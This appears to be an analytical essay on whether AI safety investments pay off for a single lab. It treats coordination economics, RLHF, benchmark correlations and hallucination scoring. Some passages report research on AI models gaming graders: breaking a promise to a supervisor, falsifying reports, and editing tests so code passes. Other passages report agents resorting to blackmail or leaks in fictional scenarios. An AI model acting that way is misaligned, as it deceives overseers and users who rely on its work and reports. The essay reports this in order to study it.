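# Which AI safety investments pay off for a single lab acting alone

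## The claim that safety needs coordination, and the test a lone lab's spending must pass

Companies that develop artificial intelligence spend part of their budgets on safety. They test models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for misuse, and sometimes delay a product to fix a fault. The stakes are highest at the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs are also businesses with close rivals, so every proposed safeguard raises the question of whether the company will recover its cost.

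A common view is that safety spending does not pay off for a lab acting alone. The lab bears the full cost, much of the benefit goes to people who never pay it anything, and competitors that skip the expense gain an advantage. If that is right, safety needs coordination, meaning an agreement among the labs or a law that binds all of them. Anthropic has popularised the opposite view, that customers want safe products and a lab that sells them will force its rivals to follow. Both views treat safety as one thing, but it includes work as different as removing factual errors from a product for banks and stopping a stranger from designing a virus, and there is no reason to expect the two to pay equally well.

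### The coordination argument

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, begins with the disadvantages of being careful. A careful company pays for data, testing and research that a careless one can skip. Its product may be slower or more limited, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed, and it turns down some lucrative projects. The money, time or model ability that a company gives up for a safety measure is the measure's *safety tax*, which papers on training call the alignment tax.

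The biggest drawback of safety work for a lab may be the time it takes. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and the first to finish gains the most because it gets customers who find it hard to switch and an early claim on scarce researchers, chips and data. If one company trims its testing to go faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives each of the others a reason to trim as well. Once all have done so, their places in the race are about the same as before, but their systems are more dangerous. This is a *collective-action problem*, a situation in which all would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others.

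The argument holds only if being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues assume this without trying to prove it. They cite research finding that late entrants often do better because they can copy the pioneer and learn from its market, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. The argument also holds only if a dollar spent on safety buys less speed than the same dollar spent elsewhere. A company has much less reason to cut a safety technique that also improves the product.

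Askell and colleagues list forces that push companies toward safety. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy elsewhere, and the maker's reputation suffers. Courts can make a company pay for the damage it does. Regulators can fine it or forbid the cheap and dangerous option. The people who run and staff AI companies also mostly do not want to hurt anyone. Askell and colleagues think forces like these are the most likely reason that drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety, since a careless firm in an established industry pays for more of its own failures.

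So the disagreement is about how strong the same forces are in AI, and Askell and colleagues judged them weaker there in 2019. Few rules were aimed at AI, and buyers could not inspect a neural network for danger, just as passengers cannot inspect aviation software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) connects this difficulty with the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars: buyers do not reward quality they cannot observe, so a seller gains from good practice only through proof that is expensive to fake, such as an outside audit.

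Much of the harm would also be an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the company that caused it. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. With AI, the buyer may not be among the people harmed. If a court system buys a tool that predicts reoffending, a biased prediction hurts the defendant.

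### How good the evidence is

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park started a regular review of the science, and both editions so far address the question. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that training a leading model is expensive (an estimated $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4) while answering one more query costs a few cents, so the leader can capture a large market quickly and the runner-up may get little. Firms in such fiercely competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety. Early commercial airlines, for instance, had thin margins and sometimes skimped on safety procedures to keep fares low. The 2025 edition cites no comparable evidence for AI because "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking". But it also notes that damage to trust and reputation could give companies stronger reasons to invest in safety than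 short-term competition would suggest.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition, treat the problem as a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a lab that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Liability law might correct this, but nobody yet knows how well, because responsibility is divided among the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model, the organisation that deploys it and the user. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on whether these work over the long term.

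The case therefore rests on economic theory and analogies with other industries. These are reason enough to take the argument seriously, but they don't show how large the shortfall is or which kinds of safety it affects. Later work has mostly restated or formalised the reasoning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) repeat it nearly unchanged, though the second grants that "some profit motive" for safety may exist. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the race itself, and Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a supply chain in which the model provider may underinvest because it does not capture all the value it creates.

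*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws a more useful distinction, between catastrophes and ordinary accidents. It identifies three incentive problems in frontier AI: safety research also benefits competitors, labs are racing for market share, and an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island reactor accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. It finds far less evidence of badly distorted incentives for product accidents, or for small, frequent accidents. If so, the coordination argument is strong for rare disasters but weak for the everyday failures that customers notice.

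### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders share part of the diagnosis. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worried while he was at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety. His remedy is a *race to the top*, in which one company's success with safer products pushes its rivals to match it. In October 2026 he said that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing that responsible development is possible, and that the strategy works only for a company at the frontier (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). Anthropic lists the race to the top among its values in *Making AI systems you can rely on* and says of building trustworthy and secure systems that "the market agrees". Co-founder Daniela Amodei says in *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will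 Reward Safe AI* that no customer asks for a less safe product.

Their favourite example is the responsible scaling policy, a public commitment to apply stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the other companies followed within a few months. Adler (2025), in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, replies that Meta took 17 months longer than Anthropic to publish its framework. Adler agrees that competition gets some faults fixed quickly, since unreliable models upset customers. But he argues that it leaves open what he calls the "adoption problem" of getting every relevant developer, including the least willing, to adopt safe enough practices. Anthropic does not rely on competition alone either, and Amodei (2026) proposes principles for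 legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The slogan conflates two claims. The first is that customers pay for safety, so it repays a lab even if nobody copies it. The second is that a lab's example changes what its rivals and regulators do. A lab can have this influence and still lose money on every safeguard. The influence can even reduce its sales, because once all its rivals have matched its safeguards, it no longer has anything special to advertise. When Amodei defended the strategy in October 2026, he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The list is decent evidence that the company is sincere about the strategy, but it is also evidence against the claim that safety pays.

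### The break-even test

A *private return* is what a safety investment brings back to the company that made it, in sales, lower losses, cheaper hiring or avoided penalties. For a lab acting alone, the investment pays when

> profit on added sales + (share of harm borne × expected harm avoided) + savings on staff > direct cost + cost of delay

Expected harm avoided is the fall in an accident's probability multiplied by the total damage the accident would do. The share of harm borne is the fraction of that damage the responsible company pays through compensation, fines, repairs or lost business. Savings on staff come from people accepting lower salaries or staying longer because they trust how the company behaves. The cost of delay is the profit the lab forgoes while the product's release is delayed. If a safeguard makes the model less useful, the lost profit is subtracted from the first term.

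The test fits inside the game that Askell and colleagues use to analyse cooperation. Call a lab's payoff *a* if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, then care is the better choice when

> p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

If a lab's rivals do nothing, *p* is zero and every term multiplied by *p* drops out. The remaining condition is *b* > *d*, which means the lab's payoff from being careful alone (*b*) must exceed its payoff from being as careless as its rivals (*d*). The break-even test itemises the difference between these two payoffs. Trust between labs and the gains from acting together are central to the remedies in the 2019 paper, but neither helps a lab whose rivals will not act.

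An invented example shows how the parts interact. A safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1.0% to 0.5%. Half a percent of $10 billion is $50 million, so the safeguard avoids $50 million of expected harm a year and society comes out $30 million ahead. A lab that bears 10% of the harm recovers $5 million and loses $15 million. It breaks even if it bears 40%, because 40% of $50 million is the $20 million it spent. It also breaks even at 10% if customers who prefer the safer product bring in another $15 million of profit. (Profit is the figure that counts; the revenue behind it would have to be larger.)

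The share of the harm that a lab bears tends to shrink as accidents grow. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay more than a tenth of the cost of a $10 billion accident, or a hundredth of a $100 billion one, whatever a court orders. Askell and colleagues note that this ceiling would lead companies to give the worst risks too little weight. At the extreme, the share falls to almost nothing. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, observed that no court would hold a developer liable for human extinction, and described the incentive as "privatized profits but socialized harms". The share is lowered further by *shared reputation*, which means that customers and regulators tend to judge a whole industry by one firm's accident, so rivals bear some of the loss of business. Shared reputation also means that a lab's own safeguards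 cannot protect it from the effects of another lab's accident.

Whether coordination would help depends on what makes up the $20 million cost. If $3 million pays for the safeguard and the other $17 million is profit lost to rivals during extra testing, a lab that bears 10% of the harm still loses $15 million by acting alone. But if the labs agree to test for equally long, customers can't switch to a faster rival, so the lab keeps most of the $17 million and could end up as much as $2 million ahead. If the whole $20 million is direct cost, an agreement changes nothing, because each lab that signs it still loses $15 million a year. Changing that result would take liability, regulation or customers who pay for the safeguard. Much of the writing on AI races uses "coordination" for both situations, but only the first is a collective-action problem among the labs, while the second is an externality.

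Some safeguards that fail the test are not worth their cost to society either. If the one in the example actually cut the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would avoid $10 million of expected harm for $20 million, and the lab would be right to refuse it. Nobody can measure the yearly probability of an accident that has never happened, so the largest term in the calculation is also the least certain for the rarest disasters.

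### Why a safe and successful lab proves little

The growth of one careful lab cannot establish that its safety spending paid off, so the arithmetic is still necessary. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the four years after he left OpenAI had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab, and Fortune (2026) reports his view that putting safety first has reassured corporate buyers. He may be right about the buyers, but an experiment compares cases that differ only in the treatment, and two AI labs also differ in their researchers, models, customers and management. A company disciplined enough to test thoroughly may also be disciplined about sales, and a rich company can afford safeguards whether or not they earn anything.

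Success can also make a lab more cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers who were behind in a mock race were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. Research on perpetual technology races, which Askell and colleagues cite, likewise implies that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. If real labs behave this way, leading labs will look safer than those behind them even if no customer cares about safety. The opposite mistake, blaming safeguards for a lab's losses, is just as easy to make, since a lab with a weak model can lose money for unrelated reasons.

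Comparisons are more informative when they hold more things constant. Examples include the same company's sales before and after a single change, buyers' choices between models of similar ability, and a settlement with a figure for how much of the damage a company actually paid.

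## Training on human feedback

OpenAI ran a comparison of this kind on GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. It made a second version that differed only in having additional training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and had people judge the two side by side. RLHF adjusts a model until it produces answers that people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and it later became a standard step in making a chatbot.

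### From backflips to chatbots

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a high score. Somebody has to define that score, which is easy for a video game but hard for cleaning a table, and a program may find ways to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this difficulty with the worry that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from human values. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano researched alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend, and eventually ran the language model alignment team (Filan, 2021).

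Their solution was to learn the score from people. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their choices by giving each clip a number *r*:

> probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If the reward model gives two clips equal numbers, people should be equally likely to prefer either one. If clip A's number is one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The program then trained to maximise the reward model's number, while people kept comparing new clips so that it could not exploit the model's mistakes. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip,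 a task with no obvious scoring formula.

Five years later OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
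2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a reward model learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractor preferred.
3. The model answered 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to score higher. A penalty kept it close to the version from step 1, because a model that optimises too hard against a reward model can find answers that score well and are bad.

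OpenAI named the result InstructGPT.

### Preferences, cost and tax

Raters compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. The test prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts written for GPT-3 and got a similar result. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the tuned models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

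Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60, about 1.6% as much, plus 4.9 for the imitation step. Ouyang and colleagues give no dollar figure for the contractors and experimental runs, but describe the whole cost as a fraction of GPT-3's. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, more alignment work was better value than a larger model.

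The reinforcement learning also came with a safety tax, as the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including answering questions about a passage, choosing a sensible ending for a text and translating French into English. The team reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original training on predicting internet text while the model learned to score well with the reward model. Scores recovered at least partly on every test and overtook GPT-3's on one, though some losses on reading comprehension and translation remained. Raters liked the answers about as much as before. The team cared about the tax because customers have an incentive to choose an unaligned model if alignment makes a model less capable.

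### Why the return was private

RLHF passes the break-even test even without the terms for accidents. The direct cost was small, and most of the lost ability could be recovered. Users could see the benefit in the first answer, and they or their employers were OpenAI's customers. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short reaction from soon after the release, notes that even people who cared only about capabilities had reason to be interested, because a model with about a hundredth of the parameters performed similarly. A smaller model is cheaper to run.

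It is less certain how much money RLHF made. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his years of work on the method, and readers argued over how far it explained the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. One commenter credited RLHF with most of that success and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra research funding. The opposing view was that imitating human-written answers works nearly as well, so RLHF made little difference to revenue. The InstructGPT results count against this view, at least on quality, because raters preferred the finished model to the imitation-only version about 73% of the time. But ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a chat window, and it was free to use. Nobody has published sales figures that separate the effects of these features from the effect of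 RLHF.

Customers paid for only part of what the safety researchers wanted. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted during training, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness and left refusals for later work. InstructGPT therefore followed most harmful instructions. When a prompt asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did, because it had become better at following anyone's instructions. Helpfulness benefited the buyer, while toxic text could hurt anyone, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to finish its work on helpfulness before starting on harmlessness.

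### Does more ability bring more safety?

If RLHF were typical, labs would make their models safer simply by making them better products. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this by measuring how strongly models' general ability correlated with their results on safety tests. They ran 26 chatbots and similar models through standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and reduced the results to one ability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation. A correlation of 1 means the safety test ranks the models exactly as the ability score does, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

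| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting round refusals | −0.31 |
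| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety tests it examined closely track general ability. For comparison, pairs of ability tests correlate at 0.68 on average. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report higher scores on these safety tests and present ordinary progress as safety work, which is the practice the paper is named after.

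A high correlation means a lab will get the property as a by-product of spending it already wants to make. This fits RLHF's commercial appeal, since models score well on human preference tests by producing good summaries, code and editing, which businesses also buy. A negative correlation means the problem grows unless somebody works on it, but the work would not necessarily lose money. Buyers might pay for resistance to jailbreaks if they knew they were getting it. Reducing sycophancy is harder to sell because users often enjoy it, as OpenAI later learned with GPT-4o.

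Two later studies support the general finding but complicate the details. One of them, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), compared 53 models on 56 tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model, correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias.

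Refusal was an exception. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Users experience this drawback of safety training directly, and making a model more capable does not automatically remove it.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, those that scored higher on knowledge tests completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety scores). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40 models, so it may partly reflect which models happened to be in the first group.

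Models of similar knowledge differed in safety depending on who made them, which is the more useful result for a lone lab. After adjustment for knowledge, the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety rankings on the blackmail and leaking scenarios and more than half on jailbreaks. The groups of models were small, and the study cannot identify the cause. Still, the pattern suggests that some developers do effective work on these problems that others skip. Wang and colleagues did not examine whether this work brought in any money.

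### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Reinforcement learning can also create a safety problem that customers cannot see. A model might learn to do what people want, or to do whatever scores well with the *grader*, the automatic process that marks its answers in training. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research changed what a model had learned about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy further on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained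 another on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

An early-stage model broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late-stage model the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap attributable to the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The grader's effect on harmless coding style choices also grew on average across 14 sets of tasks, although on some sets the increase was small or uncertain. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the model's choices changed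 much less over the training run, so a general increase in suggestibility is an unlikely explanation.

This was a single training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, whereas the reward model in RLHF imitates human raters. So the study is better evidence about the reinforcement learning that labs now use for coding and reasoning than about InstructGPT. But RLHF also trains a model against a score that stands in for what people want, so in principle it carries the same risk.

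A lab has a commercial reason to fix the faults its customers notice. Højmark and colleagues examined a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until it cheated by editing the tests meant to check its code. This model followed the grader more than the original model did, shifting its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points rather than 33. Programmers who find that an AI has rewritten their tests will complain, which gives the lab a reason to fix the model. The lab has less to gain from correcting a model that behaves well only because it expects to be graded, since buyers can't distinguish it from one that would behave well anyway.

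### Should charity pay for work that labs will do anyway?

The history of RLHF has become part of an argument about which AI safety research philanthropists should fund. Suppose a lab would spend $10 million to fix a fault that annoys its customers. If a donor pays for $3 million of that work, the lab can spend the $3 million it saves on something else, and the model ends up about as safe as it would have been without the donation. On this view, donors should leave commercially attractive safety work to the companies and fund work that no company has a reason to pay for, such as long-shot alignment research, ways to verify an international treaty, or political advocacy. Ren and colleagues give similar advice based on their correlations. They suggest that if a safety property improves with general ability, researchers should move to problems that will persist as models grow.

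RLHF looks like a good example for this side. Another comment under Christiano's post argues that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the alignment researchers. If ChatGPT added the equivalent of $10 billion to capabilities research, the early RLHF work may even have shortened the time available for harder safety problems.

One reply is that work on current products can also support later safety research. Christiano thinks the simplest plausible plans for alignment have people evaluate what an AI does and train it on those evaluations. He expects simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model could behave well until it was able to do damage too fast for anyone to correct. Researchers need a working version of the method before they can study those failures. Ouyang and colleagues likewise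 call RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. Christiano does not think this justifies all RLHF work, and he rejects the assumption that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment.

Who does the work also matters, because a lab that wants fewer complaints can stop when the complaints stop, even if its model has only learned to satisfy the grader. Researchers worried about disasters have a reason to keep looking for problems. The example of the $3 million gift assumes that the donor and the lab would fund the same research, which is often untrue.

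The value of funding this research also depends a lot on timing. In 2017, researchers were using the method to teach simulated robots to do backflips, and no lab was selling a chatbot trained with it. A donor could reasonably have doubted that a company would pay for the next five years of research. By 2026, every large lab has commercial reasons to refine the technique, so a donor who pays for another small improvement is mostly saving the labs money.

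## Fewer wrong answers for business customers

Many of the people who rely on a language model use it through a bank, an airline or a software company that has built it into its own service. When the model gives them a false answer, that company loses the customer or pays compensation, and the lab that trained the model may never hear about it. Tsoy's analysis of October 2026 finds that even a lab that bears none of this harm has a reason to spend money on making its model more reliable, though it will often spend less than the lab and its business customers would jointly want.

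### How the return reaches the provider

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots run on one lab's model. A traveller asks about cancellation terms, the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies are the clients and the lab is their provider. They act in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to buy for its model.
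2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much extra training to buy, using data from its own business.
4. The clients compete by deciding how much to sell, and prices adjust until they sell all of it.

Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the last one first and works backwards.

More training makes accidents rarer, but each additional example helps less than the one before. Tsoy writes a client's cost as

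> c = a + b / N^β

Here *c* is the cost of producing one unit of the client's product, accidents included, and *N* is the amount of safety data behind the client's version of the model. The cost *a* would remain even with unlimited data. The cost *b* comes from accidents that more data could prevent, and β sets how quickly data reduces it. Halving the preventable cost takes twice as much data if β is 1 and four times as much if β is 0.5. The curve is based on research on how language models' errors fall as training data grows, and Gordon and Loeb's model of spending on computer security also uses it.

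The data comes from two sources:

> N = k + n^ρ

The client buys *k* examples from its own line of business. The provider buys *n* general examples, where *n* starts at one to represent the safety the model has before any extra training. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well general examples transfer to the client's task. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth as much to a client as 100 of its own, but the provider's examples help every client.

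A client keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. The total at that point, *N*, is the same however many examples the provider has contributed, so for each one the provider adds, the client adds one fewer. As long as clients buy training of their own, the provider's spending therefore saves them money but does not make the chatbots any safer. The provider gets some of that money back through a higher fee. In the break-even test, the provider's share of harm borne is zero and its whole return comes from sales.

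### Clients that overspend and a provider that underspends

Fewer accidents help a client in two ways. It loses less money on each sale, and its lower costs let it undercut its rivals and sell more. Part of the second gain comes out of the rivals' profits, so it is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. Tsoy's formulas imply that a fall in one client's costs is worth more to that client than to the industry by a factor of

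> (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where *m* is the number of clients and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For five clients and a γ of 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is 1, each client then ends up with about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit.

This is too much only from the industry's point of view. If consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted, the five clients buy slightly too little, and they would buy too much only if there were eight or more of them. Even that measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition does not always bring more safety, either. Each additional rival leaves every client with fewer sales to protect, so each client buys less training.

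The provider has the opposite problem. When it bargains with a client, the two divide whatever the client gains from using the model instead of doing without it. The provider's portion is its bargaining power, φ. With φ at 0.5 and a flat subscription fee, training that saves the clients $100 brings the provider $50. The provider therefore stops buying examples when half of the saving from the next one equals its cost, while the industry would do best if it continued until the whole saving equalled the cost. If the clients also invest, the ratio between the two amounts is

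> provider's amount / industry-optimal amount = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

With φ and ρ both at 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the ratio is 0.5 squared, so the provider buys a quarter of the industry-optimal amount.

To illustrate where the money goes, suppose there are ten clients, an example costs a client $40 and the provider $1, and φ and ρ are both 0.5.

| Examples the provider buys | Saving for the ten clients | Provider's half | Provider's cost | Provider's profit | Industry's gain |
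|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 40,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The provider prefers the first row, and the industry prefers the second. If each client wants safety data worth 500 of its own examples, it buys 400 itself under the first row and 300 under the second. Travellers get the same chatbot either way, so the only harm from the provider's underinvestment is $10,000 in wasted spending.

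The shortfall can affect the traveller when clients buy no training of their own, because safety then depends entirely on the provider's effort. In Tsoy's analysis, clients buy none when the provider has enough of them to make a very large investment worthwhile. But rivalry among clients also raises what they will pay for reliability, and this can outweigh the provider's half share. With the five clients described above, a β of 1 and a subscription, the provider would buy about 11% more than the industry-optimal amount. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider *may* underinvest.

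Charging by the token, as labs usually do with businesses, reduces the provider's purchase further. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word. A per-token fee raises the client's cost for each sale, so the client sells less and loses more than a dollar of profit for every dollar the provider collects. With the same five clients, the provider's purchase falls from 25% to about 18% of the industry-optimal amount.

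Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. It arises among the clients, who would all gain by paying the provider for more training. Each client bargains separately, after the provider has made its choice, so none has a reason to pay for the others' benefit. An agreement among labs would not help, but a joint contract in which clients commit money in advance might. Tsoy suggests a subsidy to the provider, funded partly by taxes on the companies that benefit.

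Moving existing legal liability from the clients to the provider would leave everyone's profits and the amount of training unchanged, because the provider would pass the cost on through its fee. Adding new liability increases training, unless so much of the added cost is unavoidable that it mainly shrinks the business.

The analysis has one provider and similar clients. Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, in which clients pay lower fees but providers invest just as much, as long as clients can't easily switch. If switching were free, providers would cut their fees until none made a profit. The result favours a lab acting alone, since its incentive to invest does not depend on what its rivals do. The analysis applies only to ordinary errors that become rarer with more data, such as toxic replies and bad advice. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophes, because nobody can collect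 thousands of examples of them.

### Why models guess

Tsoy also assumes that more safety data never makes a model less useful. This is doubtful for factual errors. A model can give fewer wrong answers by declining to answer more often, but users will also lose some answers that would have been right.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly at OpenAI, compares models to students who guess on a hard exam. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, because it cannot tell every true statement from a plausible false one. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because later training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

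If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model should always guess. With a 20% chance of being right, it scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead subtracts a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

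Most well-known tests have no such penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) names eight that mark answers only as right or wrong, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which labs often cite when they release a model. It adds that human raters in RLHF often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so the reward model can learn to favour confidence over accuracy. InstructGPT nevertheless made up less than GPT-3 when summarising a supplied text, perhaps because raters can check a summary against its source more easily than they can check an answer given from memory.

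Kalai and colleagues want the publishers of the dominant tests to change how they score answers. They do not think that more hallucination tests will solve the problem. Until the scoring changes, a lab that trains its model to admit ignorance gives up points on tests where its rivals keep guessing. It loses money only if customers choose models by those scores.

### Guessing rates beside overall rankings

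Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, makes the same complaint about scoring and introduced a test called AA-Omniscience that deducts a point for each wrong answer. The questions are difficult and cover a broad range of facts. At its launch, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know:

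> guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions the model declined)

A rate of 50% therefore means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time and declined the other half, not that half of its answers were false. The rate alone doesn't measure usefulness, because a model that declined every question would score zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard from September 2026, at 1%.

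The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Combining the three October rates with the models' scores on the test gives approximate results per hundred questions. The last column is Artificial Analysis' overall index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work.

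| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Overall index, late October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 50 |

Which of these models is worth the most to a client depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns the client $1 and a declined question earns nothing. Opus 5.5 is worth more than Carbon if a wrong answer costs less than about 60 cents, because it answers more questions correctly. Above that, Carbon is worth more, until Argon overtakes it at about $4. Errors could easily be that expensive for a law firm or a bank. They may not be for a programmer trying out ideas, and Artificial Analysis notes that in coding, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. So a lab could find customers for a model that rarely guesses even if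 all its rivals kept guessing.

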